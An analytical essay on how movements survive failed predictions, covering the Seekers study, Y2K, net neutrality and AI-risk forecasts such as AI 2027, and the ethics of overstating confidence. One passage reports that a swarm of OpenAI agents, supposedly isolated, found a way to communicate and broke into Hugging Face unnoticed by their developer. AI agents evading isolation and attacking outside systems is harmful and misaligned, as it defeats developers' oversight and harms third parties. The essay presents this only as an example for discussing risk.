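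Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the later silence is strong, but he goes too far in calling every major claim in the book false. Kelly accepts that members kept believing for several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife, Lillian, ever formally recanted. Laughead suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which sounds more like a reinterpretation than an admission of error. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prediction failed. Gulyas also doubts that flaws in the study damage the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly supposes.

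Kelly and Gulyas could both be right, because they are talking about different beliefs. Martin and the Laugheads stopped promoting the dated prediction after it had plainly failed, but kept the claim that aliens were in contact with people, which could not be disproved by what happened on any one day.

Most studies of other groups didn't find the burst of recruiting. Kelly cites work on a Pentecostal group that didn't start recruiting after the apocalypse it predicted failed to happen, and on a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced their efforts to convert people. The Witnesses still have millions of members, so a movement can survive a failed prediction.

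Scholars dispute how often movements survive a failed prediction. Influential reviews by J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded that religious groups usually do. Kelly replies that groups which survive are easier to find and study. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 groups predict the end of the world and only 20 survive the failure. If scholars later find 18 of the 20 survivors but only 4 of the 80 that collapsed, the survival rate among the groups they find will be 82%, not 20%. Kelly checked five cases that Melton had given as examples of survival. Two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many of its members, and nobody could verify what had happened to another.

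Members may keep believing in a movement even when outsiders don't trust it and ridicule it. Kelly's paper has one small piece of evidence about outsiders who were already sympathetic. Early in 1955, a popular Detroit medium kept one of the undercover observers out of an important séance because the observer was close to the Laugheads. The medium also believed in messages from beyond, but she had warned people not to attach weight to any specific date for the flood.

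### When a failed prediction was not a mistake

A prediction can fail because people listened to it. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton pointed out that a public prediction about society becomes a new element in the situation it describes. Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Merton thought socialist preaching had helped workers organise, and that this had slowed or prevented what Marx expected. He later called such predictions "suicidal" prophecies, though "self-defeating" is now the usual word.

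The standard modern example is the year-2000 computer fault. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Some people warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail at midnight. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by most estimates, and very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

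The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that hadn't been properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. It is less clear that the bug would have caused widespread disaster without the repairs. Italy and several other countries did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the work was unnecessary, and that it would often have been cheaper to fix systems after they failed. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

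A quiet New Year can't settle this argument. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two views. On the first, the repairs cut the chance of serious failures from 80% to 4%. On the second, there was never any danger. A quiet New Year had a 96% chance of happening if the first view is right and a 100% chance if the second is, so the observer's confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to 49%. If nobody had repaired anything, it should have fallen to 17%. An uneventful outcome after heavy precautions is therefore very weak evidence against the warning, though it doesn't support the warning.

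Anyone can claim that their warning prevented the event, including people who warned of dangers that never existed. To make the claim convincing, a movement has to show that people took precautions that could have prevented the event, and that they did so partly because of the warning. It also helps to look at what happened in places that took no precautions, as Quiggin and others did.

Ehrlich can't defend his prediction by saying that it prompted people to prevent the famines. Farmers avoided them largely by growing new varieties of wheat and rice, which plant breeders had begun working on well before his book came out in 1968. He had also said that no crash programme could prevent the deaths, and someone who calls an event unavoidable can't later take credit for helping to avoid it. Prince Charles warned about what would happen if nobody acted, so he can at least make this argument, though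 he would still have to show that enough people did act.

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance can also be right even if it doesn't happen, since such events should fail to happen four times in five. Suppose an observer thinks the true chance was equally likely to be 20% or 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the observer's credence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 45%. A forecaster who said the event was certain would be proved wrong.

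This excuse gets weaker each time somebody uses it. If each of the 48 expired climate forecasts had independently had a 20% chance of coming true, the probability of all of them failing would be about one in 45,000. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about 9%. The forecasts weren't independent, because many rested on similar assumptions, so the probability of them all failing was higher than these figures. But if a movement keeps saying "it was only 20%", people will reasonably wonder whether it was 2%. Only forecasters who gave the 20% before the predicted date can use the excuse, because anybody can claim afterwards that they were never sure.

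### A failure that seems to have cost little

In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to repeal its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for faster delivery. Senator Bernie Sanders called this the end of the internet as we know it. The Senate Democrats' Twitter account warned that people would get the internet one word at a time.

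After the repeal took effect in June 2018, providers didn't begin selling web access site by site, and average broadband speeds kept rising. Researchers led by David Choffnes did find American mobile carriers slowing down video in 2018 and 2019, but some carriers had already done this while the rules were in force.

Supporters of the rules have a version of the prevention defence, which is that providers still had reasons to behave. California and other states passed their own rules, and providers knew that a court or the next administration might restore the federal ones. This is plausible but hard to test, because there was never a long period when providers could be sure that nobody would regulate them. California's law also didn't take effect until 2021, so for more than two years it was at most a threat.

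The movement's political standing seems to have survived. Jessica Rosenworcel, who had voted against the repeal as a commissioner, became the commission's chair in 2021, and in April 2024 the commission voted to restore the rules. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025 because it thought the commission lacked the legal authority to impose them, not because the predictions had failed.

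This is good evidence that the movement kept its allies after its predictions failed. It doesn't show that the failure did no harm, since the officials who restored the rules belonged to a party that had supported the rules all along. The movement was most at risk of losing the trust of people who had no firm view in 2017 and believed the warnings, and no survey seems to have followed them.

Several things may have protected the movement. "The end of the internet as we know it" has no date and no clear test. Many supporters wanted the rules because they thought providers shouldn't have the power to block websites and slow services, whether or not they used it, and that argument doesn't depend on a forecast. Rosenworcel's dissent had mostly claimed only that providers would have this power, which the repeal largely made true on the day it took effect.

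Ehrlich's losing bet became famous partly because Simon's admirers kept retelling it. Ajit Pai, who led the repeal of the net neutrality rules as FCC chair, also kept reminding people of the failed predictions, but the rules' supporters in Washington do not appear to have changed their minds.

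## How has the dispute run among people who warn about advanced AI?

People who warn about advanced AI were arguing over how certain to sound years before the main dates they had predicted. The futurist David Wood, who thinks the singularity deserves serious attention, used the name *Singularity Shadow* for the statements and attitudes of enthusiasts that make the subject easy to dismiss. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* he lists seven of them, including hype and complacency about risk. Two involve treating something as settled, either the date ("timescale determinism") or the result, whether paradise or ruin ("outcome determinism"). Schulman had made much the same complaint from outside the movement.

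Wood says critics use these mistakes as an excuse to ignore the whole idea. He calls this a bad error of reasoning because the main arguments don't depend on the mistakes. He is right about any argument that a critic can check, but outsiders have to take much of the case on trust, and in the Bovens–Hartmann model it is reasonable to trust a speaker less after hearing them make a claim one doubts. Wood also suggests that critics fear human extinction and want to believe that no machine could match the mind. This is speculation, and a critic could equally say that believers fear death and want a machine to save them.

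### Crying wolf

In 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum cautioned that people who warned of AI risk could end up crying wolf. Defenders later distinguished two versions of this charge. The first is that people have always feared new technology, including trains. This comparison is weak unless somebody once argued just as carefully that trains would wipe out humanity. The second is that people worried about AI have already predicted disasters that didn't happen. Defenders replied that events had falsified few specific predictions about AI. That may be true, but most of the warnings included no date by which they could be proved wrong.

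The charge became more damaging in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" is the critics' word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses human abilities.

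Both remarks appear in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, where the journalist Garrison Lovely introduces the interviews he published in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025. Neither official could have known the prediction was wrong, because even the best-known early forecast put the decisive events in 2027. A disappointing model in 2025 could only make those events less likely.

Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, and some worried about how failed forecasts would affect their own side. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, feared a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment" when forecasts of short timelines failed, which would also hurt people who had never made one. The model of shared reliability predicts this harm when outsiders judge a movement's members together. David Krueger, an AI researcher, feared that if 2027 was a normal year, people would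 think the whole view had been refuted.

A 2027 without superhuman AI should change the view much less than that. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 60% chance of arriving later this century, and a 10% chance of not arriving this century. They also think it has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, whenever it arrives. Their credence in such a catastrophe this century is 45%, and it should fall to about 43% if 2027 ends without superhuman AI. Someone who had announced that superhuman AI was certain to arrive in 2027 would lose far more credibility, and listeners might well stop believing their other warnings too.

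Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence". Toner similarly thought that the problem would deserve a lot of work if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Both positions are sound, because even a low probability can justify preparation. But much of the publicity had stressed imminence. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". A listener moved by that remark could fairly feel misled on hearing later that the date never mattered.

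Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is among the most prominent people to have warned of extinction from AI, but he rejected both the idea that catastrophe was inevitable and Yudkowsky's near-certainty about it. His example shows that a person can be a leading voice on the subject without claiming certainty.

### What *AI 2027* claimed

The early forecast most people had in mind was *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story in which AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the machines kill nearly everyone.

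When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced the scenario, they described themselves as "highly uncertain". They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates, by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give the event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 43% for later years or never. The most likely year is then 2027 and the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

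Many readers missed the qualifications in these predictions. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrongly writes that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The *AI 2027* forecasters said they were uncertain, and the book's claim is conditional and has no date. But the forecasters had put one year in the title and told a single vivid story, so they were partly responsible for how people remembered the forecast. Ehrlich had the same problem with his imagined history of the 1970s.

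Some readers also suspected that the date was a tactic. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, asked whether the forecasters honestly believed in such a short timeline or had chosen it to scare people. If it was a tactic, they risked exhausting their audience as well as raising a false alarm. A reply said the belief had been honest. Readers can't verify that directly, so the best evidence of honesty is a forecaster's willingness to publish a change of mind.

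The AI Futures Project published a revised forecast in December 2025, when a new model gave later dates. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, told readers of a Japanese trade site that the forecast had moved back by about four years. The writer, who edits the site's AI section, had found the original close to fortune-telling, but thought the new version seemed more realistic and was clearer about its uncertainty, and advised readers neither to accept it uncritically nor to ignore it. The revision seems to have helped the forecast's credibility with this reader, at least. But it also led to a story that the forecasters had retreated from 2027, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

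Kokotajlo defended the scenario to Lovely, saying that specific, falsifiable forecasts are valuable and that critics had overstated his confidence. He had accepted the trade-off Popper described, taking a greater risk of being wrong to say more.

### Speaking with conviction

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, gave no date in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they were almost certain that if anyone built superhuman AI, everyone would die. The book became a bestseller, as Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

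The best reason for stating the prediction so confidently is that understating a belief can also mislead people. If someone thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone but says in public only that it "raises concerns", listeners will assume the speaker thinks that outcome far less likely. Soares made a related case in a June 2025 post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urged people, including those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe. He argued that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so people who act as though their worry is shameful teach others to treat it that way.

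Soares's advice fits the experiments fairly well. Tenney and colleagues found that a confident manner keeps most of its appeal after a poor result, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't mind an uncertain forecast from an adviser who seems sure of it. The advice also doesn't require a high probability, so someone whose credence is 10% can follow it by saying "10%" without apology.

Courage doesn't justify the high probability that Yudkowsky and Soares give. By Ord and colleagues' formula, their argument can't by itself support 95% confidence in the conditional unless they are at least 95% sure that the argument is sound. Informed people such as Hinton have heard it, take the danger seriously, and still give a much lower probability. Yudkowsky and Soares may have good answers to them, but they need those answers to justify their confidence.

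In 2025, Wong thought the movement was drifting towards fatalism, and quoted Soares as saying that "we've run out of time" to develop technical safeguards. That would be fatalism about only one remedy, since someone who believes engineers can't make superhuman AI safe in time has more reason to ask governments to stop companies from building it, as the book does.

### Did talk of imminent AGI backfire?

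Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, makes a complaint that is nearly the opposite of crying wolf.

He thinks the warnings did harm because people believed them. In his view, their biggest effect was to make generative AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be, largely because of promises the companies haven't kept. Doomsday claims drowned out calmer predictions, and the government eventually believed those claims and tried to seize the technology.

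Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years wouldn't be a lot of time, but he objects to the short timelines. According to a passage he reprints from the summer of 2025, forecasts of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test".

It is hard to tell how much of the companies' power came from people who feared them, because the companies were making similar claims about their own products and investors could also see their revenue. But Marcus identifies a harm that the experiments on trust would not measure. A warning that makes a technology sound irresistible can attract the people who most want to own it, even if the speaker's credibility never suffers.

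### How the forecasts did

In February 2026 the forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of their qualitative predictions were on track.

The results behind the overall figure were very uneven. They had expected the best score on a standard programming test to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The leading companies were also closer together than in the scenario, at most two months apart instead of three to nine.

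Even an unusually specific forecast leaves room for argument about whether it came true. The forecasters chose the measures and graded their own forecast, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. When they averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, the pace came out at 75%. They said they preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power. They also admitted that one description had already been true when they published it. A reader complained that they had never defined "frequently" in a prediction about how often companies would update their models.

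At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, but the forecast dates then began to move earlier again.

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario: automated programming and then superintelligence, all in 2027 |
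| December 2025 | Model's central dates: automated programming in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| February 2026 | Median for automated programming: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Median for automated programming: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | A 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown (all of them) |

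These milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The group roughly defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The main reason for the change in November was a report by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many test results into one score and estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to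 about 1.7 times its earlier level.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. Critics had accused the group of predicting progress that was too fast, but its model turned out to be too confident that progress would be slow, as the superforecasters had been about the Mathematical Olympiad.

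That conclusion depends on METR's estimate. The 80% is a guess, as METR acknowledged, and the public version of the report left out the evidence behind some of its findings. Ramez Naam, the novelist who was certain that machine intelligence was possible but thought it far off, disputes this kind of extrapolation. His evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* comes from work inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks AI systems could complete were much shorter than the forecasts implied. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR had studied only Anthropic, so both findings could be correct.

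Even people who accepted METR's findings disagreed about how strongly to put them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer TheZvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worried that others were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility, and he advised people to plan for both outcomes. Lifland and colleagues subtitled their post *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In the text, they call this likely if there is no deliberate slowdown, and they urge companies to slow down. Someone who read only the subtitle would miss that condition, which was the point of the warning.

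At the end of November, TheZvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Aaronson, who had once expected human-level AI to take many centuries, reportedly responded to the recent run of proofs with a string of swear words in capital letters.

### Capability and catastrophe

All of this concerns what AI can do, and a forecaster can be right about that but wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. METR's figures frightened Kokotajlo, but they would please someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 and thinks it will cure most diseases. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no clear relation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run catastrophe, which is another reason not to assume that a forecaster who is right about capabilities is right about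 catastrophe.

The year's accidents are more relevant to catastrophe. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal writes that OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. People who warn about AI had long said that developers might lose control of systems nobody designed to be malicious, and this was an example. But the agents didn't try to kill anyone, and the developers regained control. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence that such a failure would end in extinction.

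### Did the warners gain or lose standing?

The doomers seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article from that September. Their return to prominence followed the July break-in and two statements by Anthropic researchers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at the company, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

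Both men said "could", and Hubinger's figure leaves nearly a 90% chance that it won't happen. So the warning that drew the most attention in 2026 was only that something could happen, with a modest probability attached. But it may have drawn that attention for reasons other than its wording. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that the claims were nothing new and complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. The men's jobs probably did make them more credible, and perhaps the resignation did too, since people are less likely to give up a job over something they don't believe.

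Fortune (2026) discussed the episode in terms of the Overton window, the range of opinions people can safely hold in politics at a given time. The claim that AI could cause human extinction had mostly been outside that range. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation.

Polls can't show that the public changed its mind. In October 2025, two months after Sacks said that the doomers were wrong, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely. In mid-September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 people. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a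 moderate one, a total of 63%. The two polls' questions were too different for the 10-point gap to mean much. Neither poll asked whether people trusted those giving the warnings.

Many commentators were still unconvinced by the warnings. David Karpf, who studies politics and technology, granted in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the Anthropic researchers meant what they said, but denied that this was a reason to believe them. He wrote that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist movement that Yudkowsky founded. If so, agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take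 the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes drawing laughs from the audience at a book talk by asking why opponents of data centres had so little to do with people who fear extinction.

Wennerberg also thought that the warners expressed themselves badly. Hubinger had announced a chance of human extinction as if it were a fun fact, while the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had obscured a 20% chance of death, enslavement or severe disruption within a year with dry qualifications. The protest group Stop AI was at least clear, with posters that read "AI will kill us all". But the group was claiming far more than either researcher had, and anyone could have stated the 20% chance clearly.

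If outsiders trust doomers less after a failed date, they should also trust sceptics less for having said that progress was about to stop. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, accused Pinker, a psychologist, of having doubted at every stage since 2019 that language models would get much more intelligent. Alexander is hardly a neutral judge. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker insists on the difference between AI safety and AI doom, which allows someone to take safety seriously without expecting a catastrophe.

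### Developers who call AI inevitable

The people building AI have also described it as inevitable, usually meaning that it can't be prevented. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on", and that even a global surveillance regime might not stop it. Anthropic has used Vinge's competition argument to justify its own work, saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

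Ball objects to the story that technical advance is "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". He thinks the industry has used this story to set the terms of the debate, and that arguing over probabilities leaves those terms in place. Weizenbaum's criticism applies more directly to the industry than to outsiders who give warnings, because a company excuses its own conduct when it says the machine would exist without it.

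The companies weakened their own claim in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to it. Neither man would have reason to discuss the pace if nobody could change it. They could still reply that one company can't slow the whole industry and that only an agreement or a law could. TheZvi reported in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published a second essay on what such a law should contain.

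## May an advocate state more confidence than the evidence supports?

An advocate may privately give an event a modest probability but think that the public needs to hear something stronger. The argument for saying it goes roughly like this:

1. If the event happens and nobody has prepared, the loss will be enormous.
2. People ignore hedged warnings.
3. People do more when a warning sounds certain.
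4. So an advocate may say "it will happen" even if the evidence supports only "it might".

High stakes are a weaker reason to overstate confidence than they seem. An advocate who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening can honestly recommend a modest precaution, because a 10% chance can be enough to justify it. Calling the event certain might persuade people to take a more burdensome precaution that a 10% chance doesn't justify, but they would then be worse off by the advocate's own estimate. Overclaiming can therefore benefit people only if the honest figure already gives them reason to act and they would ignore it.

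Anyone, including the movement's opponents, can also use high stakes to justify exaggeration. People who expect AI to cure most diseases, for example, can say that delay will lead to millions of deaths. Suppose every warning uses the word "certain", but half come from people with a well-founded credence of 90% and half from people with a well-founded credence of 10%. A listener who can't tell them apart should give each predicted event a 50% chance, which is 40 percentage points lower than the first group's evidence supports and 40 points higher than the second group's does.

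People sometimes ignore hedged warnings, but not always. Unhedged climate forecasts were more visible online, but people trust a source that gives a numerical range about as much as one that gives a single figure. In 2026, the AI warning that drew the most attention was a hedged one, that the technology "could" kill everyone.

Some evidence suggests that confidence is persuasive. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, confident advisers moved people's estimates further than unsure ones did when nobody checked the advice. But participants gave up nothing by changing their estimate of someone's weight, whereas movements ask for money, votes and bans. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, cites research suggesting that fear is a poor way to get people to work on long-term problems. He thinks nobody knows with any certainty what a given style of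 communication will achieve, since bold claims have sometimes widened the debate and sometimes provoked a backlash. If he is right, an advocate who exaggerates is being dishonest without knowing whether it will help.

### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known description of the temptation to overstate in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including all the doubts and caveats, but as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

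Critics have treated the passage as a confession. In March 1996 Julian Simon, the economist who had won the bet against Paul Ehrlich, quoted Schneider in the American Physical Society's newsletter as saying that scientists should "consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to print. In a reply published in the newsletter, Schneider complained that even Simon's corrected version left out the hope of being both effective and honest, and that critics usually omitted the phrase "double ethical bind" too. He said he had been deploring soundbite journalism, which leaves too little time to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He rejected the idea that the end justifies the means and said he had campaigned against it.

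Schneider's account fits the full passage much better than Simon's does. But the word "balance" suggests that a scientist may give up some honesty, and hoping to be both honest and effective is no guide for a scientist who can't be both. His remedies are more helpful. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at every length from editorials to books so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and to warn audiences that choosing what to do depends on values, unlike the question of what can happen and how likely it is.

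Most people will hear only the shortest version of an advocate's claim, so longer, more accurate versions don't excuse a misleading soundbite. A short statement can still be accurate. "Your house probably won't burn down, but you insure it" takes about three seconds to say and conveys both the low probability and the reason to act.

### John's case against openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John argued, more radically, that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

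John starts from how people come to accept scientific claims they can't check. They assume that scientific institutions work well enough that scientists assert only claims that meet scientific standards, and that such claims deserve belief. Climate sceptics usually share the belief in scientific standards but doubt that the institutions are working. According to John, many people judge the institutions by a false picture of science. They may think, for instance, that good science delivers certainty, so a scientist who revises a result must have done something wrong.

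John's main example is "Climategate". In 2009 a cache of emails between climate scientists became public, including one about using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". This looked like fraud to outsiders. Alfred Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, says that closer inspection of the emails showed no fraud, and that most of the controversy came from people misreading scientists' private talk. John concludes that showing people how science works can make them reject claims they ought to accept.

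*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) describes how John applies this to the duties of sincerity, transparency and honesty. He argues that sincerity isn't required, since a scientist who speaks for a panel may properly report its consensus while privately disagreeing. Transparency can destroy fragile trust. Honesty about uncertainty should be the default, but politicians may take it for incompetence or use it as an excuse for delay. In that case, a falsely precise figure could lead people to a true belief, which John calls "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. In his example, a single wolf is attacking the sheep, but the shepherd cries "a pack of wolves" because that will bring the townspeople running. The townspeople correctly believe that the sheep are in danger and save them.

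John keeps one strict rule against overclaiming, which is that scientists must avoid *wishful speaking*. *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) defines this as making a claim that isn't well established because of the benefits of other people believing it. John imagines an epidemiologist who lacks sufficient evidence that a vaccine is safe but says that it is, because even an unsafe vaccine would do more good than harm. He considers this deceitful, and therefore wrong without some special justification, despite the good consequences. John's shepherd has seen the wolf, but a contested prediction isn't well established, so a movement can't use his argument to defend calling one certain.

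### The replies to John

Alfred Moore's main objection is that well-leading fails if the audience discovers it. It also works only on people who already trust the speaker, and it is likely to harm the credibility of experts who are under suspicion. Most movements that make a contested prediction are in that position, because outsiders doubt them from the start.

Well-leading is still common. Alfred Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik as saying that economists disagree about the effects of trade agreements but leave out the caveats in public, to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". Moore also cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence that this would happen. An advocate who says that the public can't cope with uncertainty may be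 making the same mistake.

People also seldom judge experts without help. They rely on what Alfred Moore calls trust proxies, such as a parliamentary inquiry, a newspaper or a campaign group. During the AIDS epidemic, members of the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge the researchers on behalf of other patients. Distrust can therefore lead to scrutiny that improves the science, but only if the experts let outsiders see what they are doing.

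*Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* argues that Climategate is a poor example of the dangers of openness, because the scientists hadn't been open and other people released the emails. If the scientists had explained from the beginning how they weighed their evidence, their opponents would have had less to expose. This is plausible, though we can't know how the public would have reacted. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view, arguing that experts in positions of public trust have to earn it by being sincere, transparent and honest.

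*Lying increases trust in science* agrees with more of John's diagnosis. It argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it, because people idealise science. It recommends teaching people that science is fallible rather than lying to them. That is better in the long run, but too slow to help someone with a warning to give this year.

Figdor's objection is moral. John thinks wishful speaking is wrong because it treats people's beliefs as a mere means to an end. Figdor replies that the shepherd does this too, so if wishful speaking is wrong, well-leading is wrong for the same reason. The townspeople do end up with a true belief about the danger, as John could answer, but also with a false one about the number of wolves. The false belief hardly matters in John's example, because they use it for one decision and will learn the truth when they reach the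 field.

People use a prediction about 2045 for many decisions over many years, so an advocate who overstates its certainty can't confine the false belief to the decision it was meant to influence. Someone convinced that a catastrophe is certain will take the small precaution the advocate wanted, but they may also take a burdensome one, stop saving for retirement or decide not to have children.

### When caution misleads

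A speaker can also mislead people by claiming too little. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists' projections have been conservative, although sceptics have often accused the scientists of alarmism. They think scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because the profession values restraint, dispassion and moderation. The cases they discuss include the depletion of Arctic ozone and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

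Gavin Schmidt is unconvinced. He thinks these cases mainly show a preference for what scientists can quantify, and points out that other scientists have made dramatic claims on weak grounds, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. A reader who signed himself Stefan replied that such scientists are exceptions. He wrote that colleagues ridicule scientists who make bold claims, and that reports written by consensus drift towards what everyone can accept. Another reader, Urs Neu, noted that early official ranges for sea-level rise left out the possible instability of ice sheets because the models couldn't represent it. If so, a report can understate a danger even when nobody involved was afraid of drama, because readers may assume that whatever the range leaves out is zero.

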